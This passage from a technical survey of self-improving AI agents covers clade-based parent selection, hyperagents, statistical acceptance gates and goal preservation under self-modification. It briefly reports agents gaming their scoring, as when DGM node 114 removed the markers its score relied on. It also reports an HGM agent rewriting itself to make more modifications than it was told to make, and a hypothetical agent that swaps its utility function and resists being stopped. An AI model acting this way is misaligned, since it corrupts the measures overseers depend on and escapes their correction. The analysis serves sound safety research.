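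In *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (2026), Wang, Piękos and colleagues, including Schmidhuber, instead chose each parent by the results of its clade, meaning the parent and all its descendants. The name honours the biologist Julian Huxley, who wrote about clades, as well as Gödel.

### Judging an agent by its clade

Wang and colleagues define an agent's clade-level metaproductivity, or CMP, as the score that the best member of its clade can be expected to have when the search ends:

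CMP(*a*) = E[ highest *U* among *a* and its descendants at the end of the search ]

Here *U* is the share of tasks an agent solves, and E is the average over all the ways the search could go from its present state. The value depends on the remaining budget and on how the search will choose later parents.

Suppose agents A and B are both children of the initial agent. Each has two children of its own, and all six agents have attempted 20 tasks:

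| Agent | Parent | Tasks solved | Own score | Score of the whole clade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Initial agent | 12 of 20 | 60% | 27 of 60 (45%) |
| A1 | A | 8 of 20 | 40% | 40% |
| A2 | A | 7 of 20 | 35% | 35% |
| B | Initial agent | 8 of 20 | 40% | 30 of 60 (50%) |
| B1 | B | 11 of 20 | 55% | 55% |
| B2 | B | 11 of 20 | 55% | 55% |

Both changes to A made it worse and both changes to B made it better, yet a search guided only by each agent's own score would modify A again. Suppose that nothing in A's line would ever beat A itself, while B's line would on average end with an agent that solves 75% of tasks. A's CMP is then its own score, 60%, and B's is 75%, so B is the better ancestor despite its lower score.

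These values are unknown during the search, so the Huxley-Gödel Machine (HGM) estimates them with the last column of the table, the number of tasks solved by all agents in the clade divided by the number attempted. This is an average of past results, whereas CMP is an expected future maximum. The HGM narrows the difference by testing the more successful agents more often, which gives them more weight in the average.

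The HGM chooses a parent by Thompson sampling. It draws a random number for each agent from a distribution centred near the clade's score, and the agent with the highest number becomes the parent. The distribution is wide when the clade has had few tests, so agents from little-tested clades are sometimes chosen. It also narrows as the budget runs out. With the numbers above, B's number would be higher than A's about 71% of the time at the start of a search, and about 96% of the time with the same results and a tenth of the budget left.

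The HGM also separates testing from editing. The DGM gives each new agent a batch of tests, so an agent that fails the first nine tasks is still tested on the tenth. The HGM runs one test at a time, on an agent it picks by Thompson sampling from the agents' own results. It creates a new agent only when the number of agents is no more than *N*^0.6, where *N* is the number of tests run. After 800 tests it would have about 55 agents, while 800 tests at 60 per agent would cover only 13 agents.

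### How well the estimate predicts

Wang and colleagues compared the estimate for each agent with the best score its descendants reached by the end of a run. To avoid including the answer in the estimate, they left out the agent's own results and the branch containing its best descendant. For the DGM and SICA, they used the agent's own score as the estimate.

On 60 SWE-bench Verified tasks, the correlation was 0.78 for the HGM, 0.44 for SICA and 0.29 for the DGM, with agents weighted by the number of tests behind each prediction. On Polyglot, the correlations were 0.63, 0.27 and 0.38 respectively. Without the weighting, the HGM's advantage shrinks on SWE-bench (0.51 against 0.44 for SICA) but grows on Polyglot.

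An agent's own score is therefore a rather poor guide to its descendants. It is less clear that some agents are better than others at producing good descendants. A clade's score would predict better than a single agent's score even if every edit had a random effect, because it pools the tests of many related programs and so contains less noise. Rong He's analysis of the DGM found no sign that stronger agents made better edits. The HGM's estimate also has no advantage for a new agent, which has no descendants, so its clade's score is just its own.

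### What the theorem assumes

Wang and colleagues prove that anyone who knew the true CMP of every agent could reproduce the decisions of a Gödel machine. The theorem applies to a simplified Gödel machine, under these assumptions:

- Only the final agent's performance counts, and there is no reward along the way.
- Performance means results on tasks that one can repeat, with the same expected result whenever the test takes place and whatever came before.
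- The machine's axioms are complete and include full knowledge of the utility function.
- The budget is finite and known.
- Searching for proofs costs nothing.
- Every self-modification costs exactly one unit of the budget.

The simplified machine holds two agents, a parent and its child. At each step it keeps one, which then produces a new child. It can't return to a discarded agent, so its final agent must belong to the clade of the one it keeps. Each agent's CMP therefore equals the expected result of keeping that agent, provided that the machine also chooses well later. If an oracle (a source that always gives the true value) supplied both CMPs, the machine could choose without a proof by keeping the agent with the higher CMP, or the parent if they were equal.

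The proof is simple because the assumptions remove most of the original problem's difficulty. Schmidhuber's machine had a single lifetime and lost reward while it searched for proofs, and its optimality theorem accounted for that loss. The assumption of complete axioms also rules out the possibility that a real improvement is unprovable.

The HGM has no oracle, and the guarantee doesn't carry over to its estimate. In the invented family, the clades of A and B differ by 5 points, but with 60 tests each, the standard error of that difference is about 9 points, so luck could easily have put them in the wrong order. More tests would reduce this error, but even a perfectly measured average of past results wouldn't reflect a discovery that the clade has yet to make. The theorem also doesn't cover how much harm a small error in CMP would do. A Gödel machine with true axioms never makes a rewrite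 that lowers its expected utility, whereas the HGM can use its whole budget on the wrong line.

One agent that the HGM produced also violated the last assumption. It had changed its own code so that, when told to modify itself once, it made several modifications in a row.

### Results and cost

Wang and colleagues gave the three systems the same initial agent and 800 tests each. GPT-5 made the changes and the cheaper GPT-5 mini solved the SWE-bench tasks, while two Qwen3-Coder models did the same jobs on Polyglot. The table gives the score of the agent each system finally chose, with the processor time it reserved:

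| System | SWE-bench, 60 tasks | CPU-hours | Polyglot | CPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial agent | 40.0% | – | 20.3% | – |
| SICA | 50.0% | Did not finish | 25.4% | 572 |
| DGM | 53.3% | 1,231 | 27.1% | 2,385 |
| HGM | 56.7% | 517 | 30.5% | 347 |

The HGM's lead over the DGM on SWE-bench is only two tasks out of 60, which could well be due to chance. The saving in processor time is much larger, but it comes at least partly from running edits and tests in parallel, which keeps processors from sitting idle. The comparison doesn't show how much the clade measure contributed. All these experiments cost about $5,000, less than a quarter of the cost of the DGM's original SWE-bench run, which used other models and many more tests.

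A longer search, with 8,000 tests on all 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks, raised the score with GPT-5 mini from 53.2% to 61.4%. Wang and colleagues then tried the resulting agent on SWE-bench Lite, a related set of 300 tasks. On the 207 Lite tasks that aren't in Verified, it solved 40.1%, compared with 34.8% for its initial ancestor and 39.6% for SWE-agent, a leading human-designed agent, with the same model. The improvement over its ancestor carried over to unseen tasks. The claim of "human-level" design is based on a near tie with SWE-agent, which solved one fewer task.

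### Making the editing procedure editable

The HGM changes how a search picks parents, but people still write the rule for picking them. The DGM's instructions for each edit also came from a fixed step outside the agents' code, so no agent could improve them.

Yin and colleagues introduced Gödel Agent, an earlier attempt to let a language-model agent rewrite itself, in 2024. According to Zhou's *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026), it modified its own code at run time, whereas a DGM parent edits a copy.

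In *Hyperagents*, Zhang and colleagues kept the DGM's archive but replaced the fixed instruction step. A hyperagent is a single program containing a task agent, which does the work, and a meta agent, which edits the program. Because the meta agent is part of the program, it can edit itself. At the start, the task agent makes one call to a language model, and the meta agent's instruction is to modify any part of the code. The meta agent can also read earlier agents' results and see how many iterations remain.

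The hyperagent can change its prompts, tools, memory, error handling and the order and number of its calls to the model. It can't change the model's weights, the tasks, the scoring, the number of iterations or, in the main experiments, the rule for choosing parents. Zhang and colleagues kept the scoring out of reach partly to prevent agents from gaming it. They acknowledge that an agent could still exploit weaknesses in the training tasks, as the DGM's node 114 did with its markers.

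### Coding, paper review and robots

On Polyglot, hyperagents did about as well as the DGM, although nobody had designed their editing procedure for coding. Their median score on the full benchmark over five runs rose from 8.4% to 26.7%, a slightly larger gain than the DGM's, but they started from a lower score.

Zhang and colleagues then ran a search on two other kinds of work at once. In paper review, the agent read an AI research paper and predicted whether a conference had accepted it. In robotics, it wrote a reward function, the formula that tells a learning algorithm how well a simulated four-legged robot is doing. The agents practised on a robot that had to walk forward, but the final test was to make it raise its body as high as possible. The table gives median test scores after 100 iterations:

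| Version | Paper review | Robotics |
|---|---|---|
| Initial agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Hyperagents | 0.710 | 0.372 |
| Initial meta agent makes all edits | 0.0 | 0.213 |
| No archive | 0.0 | 0.116 |
| Original DGM | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| DGM with instructions rewritten by hand | 0.590 | 0.348 |

The initial agent scored zero in paper review because it gave its answers in the wrong format, so part of the rise to 0.710 came from learning to answer "accept" or "reject". The robotics result is easier to interpret. Rewarding height directly, which scores 0.348, produces a robot that stands as tall as it can, whereas the hyperagents' reward functions almost always made it jump.

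Hyperagents significantly outperformed the original DGM and both versions of hyperagents with a part removed. Their lead over the DGM with handwritten instructions was not statistically significant. An editable procedure therefore did at least about as well as one that people had adapted to the work, and nobody had to adapt it by hand. But a run used a lot of compute, about 84 million tokens, including 33 million for the edits.

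### Did the better editor work elsewhere?

Zhang and colleagues tested the meta agent separately from the task agent by having it produce task agents for a new domain, grading solutions to mathematical olympiad problems. They kept the meta agent fixed, ran it for 50 iterations, and measured how far the best task agent improved on the starting score of 0.

| Moved from the earlier runs | Median improvement | 95% confidence interval |
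|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.0 | 0.0–0.13 |
| Task agent only | 0.10 | 0.0–0.56 |
| Meta agent only | 0.62 | 0.55–0.66 |
| Both | 0.63 | 0.54–0.63 |

The improvement in editing clearly transferred. This result compares editors on equal terms, which the evidence for the DGM did not. Agents from the DGM with handwritten instructions brought no benefit when Zhang and colleagues transferred them in a similar way.

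Here too, the initial agent scored 0 because it answered in the wrong format. The experiment shows that the transferred meta agents could find and fix such problems, while the initial meta agent mostly could not. But the gain of 0.62 doesn't mean that the transferred agents taught the model to grade, because fixing the format lets the score reflect all the grading ability the model already had.

The code suggests how they did it. Without being asked, some meta agents had added records of every version's scores and a memory for conclusions about past edits. In one case, an agent was accepting 99% of papers and was right only 49% of the time. The hyperagent had built a check for such one-sided answers, also without being asked, and accuracy rose to 63% after the hyperagent corrected the prompt.

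The head start mattered less in a longer search. When the meta agent could keep changing for 200 iterations, runs that began with transferred hyperagents reached a median of 0.64 in grading, which was not significantly higher than the 0.61 for runs that began from scratch. Zhang and colleagues see this as a sign that improvements might accumulate from one run to the next, but the result is equally compatible with a head start that fades.

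In one experiment, hyperagents could also rewrite the rule for choosing parents, which started as random choice. In every run, they came up with a rule that favoured high scores but gave a bonus to agents with few children, a well-known approach to this kind of problem. With these rules, the average test score over paper review and robotics was 0.491, compared with 0.428 for random choice and 0.532 for the handwritten rule. None of these differences was significant.

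### Where the gains level off

Zhang and colleagues report that progress reached a plateau within a few hundred iterations, whereas it should speed up if better editors keep producing still better editors. They suggest that the fixed tasks and scoring may have caused the plateau, and say that their results don't establish self-accelerating improvement.

A plateau in the score doesn't prove that the editor has stopped improving. Reviewers often disagree about papers, so no agent could predict every decision, and a better editor would have little room to raise the score. One could test for continued improvement by comparing meta agents from before and after the plateau on new work, as in the grading experiment.

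The model's ability can also limit improvement. In Zhou's three-layer system, one language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Preview, plays text-based games, edits the program through which it plays, and edits the strategy for making those edits. The code that runs this last kind of editing stays fixed. Progress in the games rose by 39.3 percentage points in BabyAI, 33.0 in Crafter, 25.0 in TextWorld and 15.0 in MiniHack. It didn't improve in NLE, a much harder game environment. Zhou attributes this to the model's lack of ability and to a lack of useful feedback, since the search can't use scores to choose between versions that all fail.

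## Statistical acceptance tests for self-changes

The Darwin and Huxley-Gödel machines use scores to choose which agents to develop, but they don't require evidence that any single change helped. Other designs keep a change only if measurements support it. Such a test can accept a good change without a proof, but it can also accept a bad change that scores well by chance, so much of the work on these designs aims to limit the effect of chance.

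### Undoing changes that don't pay

*Shifting Inductive Bias with Success-Story Algorithm, Adaptive Levin Search, and Incremental Self-Improvement* (Schmidhuber, Zhao and Wiering, 1997) describes a learner that changes its policy freely and later undoes the changes that did not improve its reward. Before each change, it saves the old values on a stack, where the last record added is the first removed. The stack also holds tags, each recording a time and the total reward up to that time.

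At a checkpoint, the success-story algorithm compares two rates of reward:

(*R*(*t*) − *R*(*t*′)) ÷ (*t* − *t*′) > (*R*(*t*) − *R*(*t*″)) ÷ (*t* − *t*″)

Here *t* is the current time, *R*(*t*) is the total reward so far, *t*′ is the time of the latest tag and *t*″ is the time of the tag below it, or 0 if there is none. If reward has come in faster since *t*′ than since *t*″, the algorithm keeps the recent changes and adds a tag for the current time. Otherwise it restores the values saved since *t*′, removes that tag and repeats the comparison for the next pair down.

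Suppose the repair shop's program has a checkpoint every 100 days and makes one change after each. On day 100 there is no earlier tag, so the program records one and makes change A. The next two checkpoints go as follows:

| Day | Total reward | Rate since latest tag | Rate since tag below | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 300 | 2.00 (from day 100) | 1.50 (from day 0) | A stays, and the program makes change B |
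| 300 | 450 | 1.50 (from day 200) | 1.75 (from day 100) | The program undoes B |
| 300 | 450 | 1.75 (from day 100) | 1.50 (from day 0) | A stays |

The rate for A includes all reward since day 100, including reward earned after later changes. An early change therefore gets credit if it makes later ones more useful. The elapsed time includes time spent on learning, because the clock keeps running while the program computes.

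Schmidhuber and colleagues combined this test with a proposer called adaptive Levin search. Levin search gives more time to likelier programs, like a Gödel machine's first proof searcher. After a success, the adaptive version raises the probability *P* of each instruction used in the winning program:

*P* ← *P* + γ(1 − *P*)

With γ at 0.2, an instruction with a probability of 10% rises to 28%. This helps if the next problem resembles the last one, but it can also tie the search too closely to old problems, and the proposer has no safeguard against that. The success-story algorithm undoes the adjustments when rewards slow down. Schmidhuber and colleagues report much shorter searches on a series of increasingly complex, partially observable environments.

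The algorithm's weakness is that it tests each change on a single stretch of experience. Suppose the shop makes change C after day 300, and roadworks then keep every customer away until the next checkpoint on day 500. The total is still 450. The rate since day 300 is 0, so the algorithm removes C. The rate since day 100 is now 0.875, below the lifetime rate of 0.9, so it removes A too, although neither change did any harm. A busy season can protect a bad change in the same way. Schmidhuber and colleagues accept this because the learner can't repeat its life under the old policy. They treat survival as provisional, and every surviving change has to pass again at later checkpoints.

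They also let the policy decide when checkpoints happen, which is useful if rewards arrive late. But this gives the policy some control over its own test, and a policy that kept postponing checkpoints would keep all its changes.

### Why a higher score isn't enough

An agent that runs on a computer can usually try its old and new versions on the same tasks. The obvious rule is to keep the new version if it scores higher. *PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) tested this rule on small language models that improved their own prompts, with 40 mathematics problems as the acceptance test. When no real improvement was available, the agents still made 13 to 21 changes per run, and 72–100% of those changes brought no gain on a separate set of problems. The most fragile agent lost 4.9 points.

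Each comparison is another chance for a useless edit to pass because it happens to suit a few of the 40 problems. The agent then builds on that edit. ZayxShawn compares this to a researcher who tests many hypotheses on one dataset and publishes whatever looks significant.

### The Statistical Gödel Machine

*SGM* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) proposed the Statistical Gödel Machine (SGM) to control this kind of error. It keeps the Gödel machine's rule that a change must be justified before it takes effect, but requires statistical evidence instead of proof. Any proposer can suggest changes. A test program runs the current version and the candidate under matched conditions, and a gate accepts the candidate only if the differences in their results are strong enough evidence of an improvement.

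One of the gate's tests uses Hoeffding's inequality, a bound from 1963 on how far an average can stray by chance. If *n* independent differences all lie between *a* and *b*, the gate accepts when:

average difference − (*b* − *a*) × √(ln(1/δ) ÷ 2*n*) > 0

The error rate δ is the highest acceptable probability of passing a change that brings no gain. The subtracted term allows for luck and shrinks as the number of trials, *n*, grows. The designer must fix *n* in advance, because checking after every trial and stopping at the first good result gives a useless change many chances to pass by luck.

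The other main test uses e-values and allows such checking. An e-value is a number, never negative, whose average is at most 1 if the change brings no gain. The gambler's stake in Rong He's analysis of the DGM was one. In SGM, each paired difference *X*, scaled to lie between −1 and 1, multiplies the evidence by:

*e* = 1 + λ*X*

As in that analysis, λ sets the size of the bet. If the candidate is no better, the chance that the product of these factors ever reaches 1/δ is at most δ. The gate can therefore check the product after each trial and accept the candidate once the product reaches this threshold, which is again 20 for an error rate of 5%. According to *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection* (2026), multiplying e-values from different times preserves this protection.

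ZayxShawn uses a simple version with λ = 0.5 and ignores tasks that both agents solve or both fail. The evidence is multiplied by 1.5 when only the candidate solves a task and halved when only the current agent does. Eight wins in a row give 1.5⁸, or about 25.6, which is enough. But the evidence tends to grow only if the candidate wins more than about 63% of the tasks on which the two differ. A smaller λ would suit a modest improvement better but take longer to confirm a large one.

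Wu and colleagues set λ to 1 in their 2025 experiments, which is risky in principle because a single difference of −1 permanently reduces the product to 0. They also carried the product over from one candidate to the next. If a good change ended with a product of 25 and the next candidate, slightly worse than the current version, multiplied it by 0.9, the result of 22.5 would still pass. The mathematical guarantee against accepting a worse candidate this way holds only if no earlier candidate was a real improvement. In the calculations in their 2026 revision, the product restarts at 1 for each test.

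### How many trials a test needs

Suppose two agents attempt the same tasks. A task counts as 1 if only the new agent solves it, −1 if only the old one does, and 0 otherwise. The range *b* − *a* is then 2. With an error rate of 5%, ln(1/δ) is about 3.00, so a Hoeffding test passes when the average gain exceeds:

2 × √(3.00 ÷ 2*n*)

For an observed gain of 2 points, or 0.02, *n* must be about 2 × 3.00 ÷ 0.02², which is 15,000. The DGM tested agents on 60 tasks, for which the threshold is 2 × √(3.00 ÷ 120), or about 0.32. A test of that size could therefore certify only a gain above about 32 points, which is more than the DGM's best agent gained over its whole SWE-bench run. SWE-bench Verified has far fewer than 15,000 tasks, and testing one agent on that many would cost about $87,500 at the DGM's prices.

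Hoeffding's bound is conservative because it allows for the worst case, in which every task counts as 1 or −1. Two versions of an agent usually agree on most tasks. Suppose they differ on 10%, with the new version winning 6% and losing 4%. The gain is again 2 points, and the number of trials needed depends heavily on the test:

| Test | What it uses | Trials needed |
|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | Only the range of the differences | About 15,000 |
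| Empirical Bernstein | The range and the measured variance | About 4,100 |
| Exact paired test | Wins and losses on tasks where the agents differ | About 800 |

The paired test is the easiest to check by hand. The two agents' results differ on 80 of the 800 tasks, and the new agent wins 48 of those. If neither agent were better, each of the 80 would be like a fair coin toss, and the chance of the new agent winning at least 48 would be about 4.6%. The middle row uses the empirical Bernstein formula given by Wu and colleagues, which works best when the differences vary little.

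With these numbers, an observed gain of 2 points just passes. A change with a true gain of 2 points would score below that about half the time, so detecting it reliably takes more trials. Larger gains take far fewer trials to detect, so a test based on e-values can stop early. When ZayxShawn hid one large improvement among useless edits, the test accepted only that improvement in every run and used about 18% fewer evaluations than a rule that keeps any edit with a higher score.

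### Spending an error budget

An error rate of 5% per decision isn't enough for a system that makes many decisions. If 100 useless candidates each have a 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is over 99%. SGM therefore sets a total error budget for the whole run and divides it among the rounds. For *B* rounds and a total of δ, round *t* gets:

δₜ = δ ÷ (*t* × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*B*))

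If the allowed chance of a false acceptance is 10% in total over six rounds, the first round gets 4.1%, the third 1.4% and the sixth 0.7%. The six shares add up to 10%, so the chance of at least one false acceptance is no more than 10%.

Most candidates fail a first screening that takes little compute, and the share of the budget reserved for their round is wasted. Wu and colleagues proposed using the budget only on candidates that reach a full confirmation test, with the largest share going to the first such test, whichever round it falls in. To compare the two schedules, they added an artificial gain of 4 percentage points to each candidate's confirmation results. The new schedule ran its first confirmation test in round 1 and accepted the candidate. The old one ran its first in round 3, with a third of the allowance, and accepted nothing. Because the schedules ran confirmation tests in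 different rounds, the result is more an illustration of the idea than a fair comparison.

When a single error budget covers the whole run, each test is stricter than the last. In the revision, Wu and colleagues calculated how often a real gain of 0.10, on results of +1 or −1, would pass a confirmation test of up to 512 trials. At an error rate of 5%, their e-value test would accept the gain 28.7% of the time. By the tenth confirmation under a shared budget of 5%, the acceptance rate would fall to 4.6%, and no test with the same error rate and number of trials could exceed 14.6%.

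They also proved that if each test can use only a fixed number of such trials and the error allowances must add up to a fixed total, the system will almost surely accept only finitely many changes, however long it runs. The theorem assumes that past results don't count as evidence for later candidates, and it gives no useful estimate of when the changes would stop. Still, it shows that limiting errors over the system's lifetime can conflict with continued improvement.

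### What the SGM experiments found

The 2025 experiments mostly changed training settings and compared the resulting models over several seeds, which are random starting points for training. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, the gate rejected the changes in nine of ten rounds. In the sixth round, it accepted new values for two settings after accuracy over 30 seeds appeared to rise from 56.05% to 61.56%.

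The clearest example of why a second test is useful came from ImageNet-100, which has larger photographs. In screening with four seeds, one change seemed to add 2.9 points. With 12 new seeds and longer training, it scored 72.62% against the current version's 76.65%, so the gate rejected it. On CartPole, the pole-balancing task, the current version was already close to the maximum of 500, and the gate rejected all eight candidates. On LunarLander, a simulated landing task, the gate accepted a change that seemed to raise the average reward from −479.5 to 33.7.

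The acceptances were less secure than they looked, because Hoeffding's test is valid only if every difference lies within the stated range. Accuracy can differ by up to 100 points in either direction. With that range, 30 seeds and a 10% error rate, the test requires a gain of about 39 points, far more than 5.51. For LunarLander, Wu and colleagues set the limit at 600 units of reward, but the largest measured difference was about 1,345.

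Their September 2026 revision corrects much of this. It no longer counts the LunarLander gain, or an earlier one on the simpler CIFAR-10 dataset, as certified, and it reduces the reported CIFAR-100 gain from 5.51 points to 1.538. The rejections are easier to defend because rejecting a change requires no evidence. But a gate that rejected everything would also have passed those tests, so they provide little evidence of whether SGM can recognise an improvement.

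The revision adds controlled experiments on that question. In one, a program estimated the areas under 36 curves and could change how finely it divided each curve. At the reported strictness, 76.5% of runs accepted at least one harmful change when the program adopted every change that passed the quick screening, and none did when changes also had to pass a confirmation test.

Another experiment simulated 2,000 runs of 40 rounds each. Some candidates had a large benefit, some a small one and some none, and others did harm. The table compares an error rate of 5% per test with a budget of 5% for the whole run:

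| Largest available gain | Error limit | Runs with a false acceptance | Good changes accepted per run | Final utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 5% per test | 3.95% | 5.36 | 1.303 |
| 0.25 | 5% per run | 0.15% | 5.03 | 1.254 |
| 0.10 | 5% per test | 3.95% | 1.30 | 0.121 |
| 0.10 | 5% per run | 0.15% | 0.32 | 0.031 |

The shared budget had little downside when large gains were available, but when gains were small it blocked three quarters of the good changes that the looser rule accepted. It also prevented very little harm, since nearly all of the looser rule's false acceptances were changes with no effect, and only 0.05% of that rule's runs accepted a harmful change. The shared budget would make more sense where one harmful change could do great damage, a case the simulation did not include.

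*Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (Gao, Qi and Cui, 2026) relaxes the limit on the chance of accepting any bad change. Its method, TRUST, instead controls the expected share of bad changes among those accepted. TRUST sets the error level for each test by multiplying a portion of the remaining error budget by one more than the number of changes accepted so far. After nine acceptances, the same portion allows ten times the error level it allowed at the start, because one bad change out of ten is a smaller share than one out of one.

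A language model sets the size of each slice after reading the proposed change and the results of earlier rounds. It must do so before the test begins, so poor judgement can waste the budget but can't invalidate the guarantee. TRUST also requires stronger evidence from tasks used in earlier rounds, since candidates may have adapted to them. The guarantee assumes that this correction is large enough.

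In question-answering and programming experiments, on average 45.59% of accepted changes brought no gain under the rule of keeping any higher score, compared with 2.78% under TRUST. Gao and colleagues report an average final gain of 24.84 points for TRUST, the highest of the methods they compared. The designer may tolerate small losses, which makes good changes easier to accept. But losses within the tolerance don't count as errors, so with a tolerance of 1 point, twenty changes that each lose just under a point could lower the score by nearly 20 points without breaking the limit.

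### Keeping the ability to learn

A change can improve a system's current score but make it worse at learning from new data. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025) analyse this risk in *Utility-Learning Tension in Self-Modifying Agents* through capacity, which is how many different patterns a family of models can fit. They measure capacity mainly by VC dimension, the largest number of examples that the family can label in every possible way.

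A rule that calls a repair job long if it takes more than *c* hours has a VC dimension of 1, because some choice of *c* gives any single job either label, but no *c* makes a 2-hour job long and a 5-hour job short. A lookup table with room for every job can produce any labels for any number of jobs, so its capacity is unlimited. It can match all of a repair shop's records and still be useless for new jobs.

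Wang, Dorchen and Jin study when a system can learn to a given accuracy from a fixed amount of data, whatever the source of the data. They prove that a self-modifying system keeps this ability if and only if a single finite limit applies to the capacity of every model it can reach by changing itself. With such a limit, enough data brings the measured errors of all the models close to their true errors. Without one, the system can always reach models flexible enough to fit the available examples and be wrong about the rest.

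Requiring proof doesn't remove the danger. The agent in their analysis changes itself only after proving that the change immediately raises its utility. If its utility rewards a good fit to current data and adds a small bonus for capacity, there is always another change that enlarges the model and provably raises utility. A Gödel machine must prove a target theorem about reward over the rest of its life, so it would reject an enlargement that its axioms showed to be harmful later.

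As a safeguard, Wang, Dorchen and Jin propose an acceptance test with two parts:

measured error of new model ≤ measured error of old model − (2ε + τ)

capacity of the new model's family ≤ *K*(*m*)

Here ε is the largest likely gap between a measured error and the true one. It appears twice because the old model's error may be measured too high and the new one's too low. The margin τ is the smallest real improvement worth accepting, and *K*(*m*) is a cap that can grow with the number of training examples, *m*. If ε is 3 points and τ is 1, the measured error must fall by at least 7 points, which ensures that the true error falls by at least 1. If the system starts with a true error of 30% and its best reachable model has 10%, it can then make at most 20 changes.

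A single ε covers every model under the cap, so the system can test many candidates on the same data without dividing an error budget among them, as long as the designer fixes the cap and margins before seeing that data. This requires a larger ε, which grows roughly with the square root of the ratio of capacity to the number of test examples. In one of their experiments, a system that kept expanding its models ended with a test loss of 0.409, while one that used the two-part test ended with 0.350.

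The theorem is about the worst possible source of data, so it doesn't imply that a system without a cap will fail on the data it meets. Large neural networks often do well on new data despite having far more capacity than such theorems allow. Wang, Dorchen and Jin reply that hundreds of successive expansions could build up a risk that one large model doesn't have. This is plausible, but their theorem doesn't measure how fast the risk grows.

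The cap is also hard to apply to agent code. If an agent's foundation model is fixed and its code is limited to 100 kilobytes, or 800,000 bits, its VC dimension is at most about 800,000. This is finite, as the theorem requires, but with 500 test tasks, ε would be around √(800,000 ÷ 500) = 40. An error rate can't exceed 1, so the test would never accept a change. A designer would have to use a much tighter limit or a rough substitute for capacity, such as the number of tools, and the guarantee holds only if the substitute never understates the true capacity.

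The same concern applies to human corrections. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) argues that if an agent can expand without limit, a finite set of safety corrections may no longer generalise to new situations. The agent could then comply in every corrected case but behave badly in others, without any drop in its score on the original task.

### What the measurements leave out

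A statistical test supports a claim only about the quantity it measures, on tasks like those in the test. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (2026) counts a change as reliable if it raises the expected reward over the tasks users bring. This goal is sensible, but it ignores anything the reward doesn't measure. If the shop's test measures only waiting time, a program could pass by giving mechanics too little time to check the brakes. More trials would make its advantage in waiting time more certain, but they wouldn't detect the inadequate brake checks.

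Acceptance tests catch more harmful changes when they measure more than the failure a change was meant to fix. *Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification* (2026) describes a separate program that replays old cases before an agent may keep a new rule. Of the 383 changes the program rejected on this evidence, 211 had improved the failure that prompted them but damaged behaviour it was meant to protect. A test of the original failure alone would have accepted all 211. Each round checked at most two protected cases, so the program probably missed other damage. Performance also fell as rules that had passed individually accumulated, which suggests that the whole set needs to be tested periodically.

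In September 2026, OpenAI proposed requiring safety cases before frontier training runs continue. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough. It can cover qualities that no score measures, but someone still has to think of them.

Conditions can also change after a test, as they would for a repair shop during the Christmas rush. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) warns that a system may keep updates whose safety assumptions don't hold elsewhere. The success-story algorithm has an advantage here because it retests old changes at every checkpoint, though it can't distinguish poor results caused by a change from those caused by temporarily worse conditions.

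SGM's certificates don't always remain valid when conditions drift or results are correlated, although Wu and colleagues wrote in 2025 that they would, and would only become conservative. For example, if a test program accidentally recorded each of six results ten times, the gate would count them as 60 independent trials and overstate the evidence.

Finally, a change can affect the measurement used to test it, as when the DGM's node 114 removed the markers that its score relied on. Every further trial would have given the same false result, so with a stricter error rate or a larger sample, the gate would only have accepted the change at a higher confidence level.

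## Whether the original goal survives self-modification

A system can pass every acceptance test and still end up pursuing a different goal from the one its designers gave it. In 2008, Steve Omohundro argued that any sufficiently intelligent system will try to keep its goal, because the goal is more likely to be achieved if later versions of the system also work towards it. Everitt, Filan and colleagues formalized this argument in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016) and found that it depends on how the agent values its own future.

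### Three ways to value a self-change

In their model, an action has two parts: a move in the outside world and a choice of the utility function that the agent will use from the next step onwards. The agent's policy is the rule that picks each action from the history so far. Write *u* for the present utility function and *u*′ for the one that the action installs. Write π for the present policy and π′ for the policy the agent would follow with *u*′. The agent takes the action with the highest value *Q*, which one can define in three ways:

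Hedonistic: *Q* = E[ *u*′(*h*) + γ × *V*(*h*, π) ]

Ignorant: *Q* = E[ *u*(*h*) + γ × *V*(*h*, π) ]

Realistic: *Q* = E[ *u*(*h*) + γ × *V*(*h*, π′) ]

Here *h* is the history after the action, and *V* is the value of everything that comes later, calculated the same way. The number γ, between 0 and 1, makes later utility count for less. A hedonistic agent judges each future step by the utility function it will have at that step. An ignorant agent uses its present utility function but predicts the future as if its present policy would choose all later actions. A realistic agent also uses its present utility function, but accounts for the new policy choosing those actions.

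Everitt and colleagues give the example of a chess program that earns a reward between 0 and 1 at each step. It discovers a bug that lets it replace its utility function with one that always returns 1. Suppose it can choose between two actions that make the same chess move now, but one keeps the utility function and the other replaces it. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, a utility of 1 at every step adds up to 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. If the program keeps the old function, it plays well and earns an average reward of 0.6 per step. If it switches to the new one, every move has a utility of 1, so it plays carelessly and earns 0.1 per step.

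| Agent | Value of keeping | Value of replacing | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 6 | 10 | Replace |
| Ignorant | 6 | 6 | Either |
| Realistic | 6 | 1.5 | Keep |

The realistic agent assigns 0.6 to the present move and only 0.9 in total to all the careless moves after it. The ignorant agent expects to keep playing well however it modifies itself, so it may replace its utility function by accident. The hedonistic agent has an incentive to replace its own. According to Everitt and colleagues, in the worst case the hedonistic agent would then care only about surviving to keep its perfect score, and people might have trouble stopping it.

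For the realistic agent, they prove that at every step *t*:

*Q*₁(*h*, πₜ(*h*)) = *Q*₁(*h*, π₁(*h*))

Here π₁ is the agent's first policy, πₜ is its policy at step *t* after any self-modifications, and *Q*₁ is the realistic value under its first utility function. So however many times the agent modifies itself, its next action is as good, judged by that first utility function, as the one its first policy would have chosen. The agent can still make harmless changes, such as computing the same actions faster, and the designer doesn't have to penalise self-modification to prevent harmful changes.

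The theorem assumes that the first policy is already optimal and that the agent knows what each self-modification would do. It also covers only situations the agent's own actions lead to, so a later policy could act badly in a situation the agent never expected to reach.

### A faithful machine with the wrong goal

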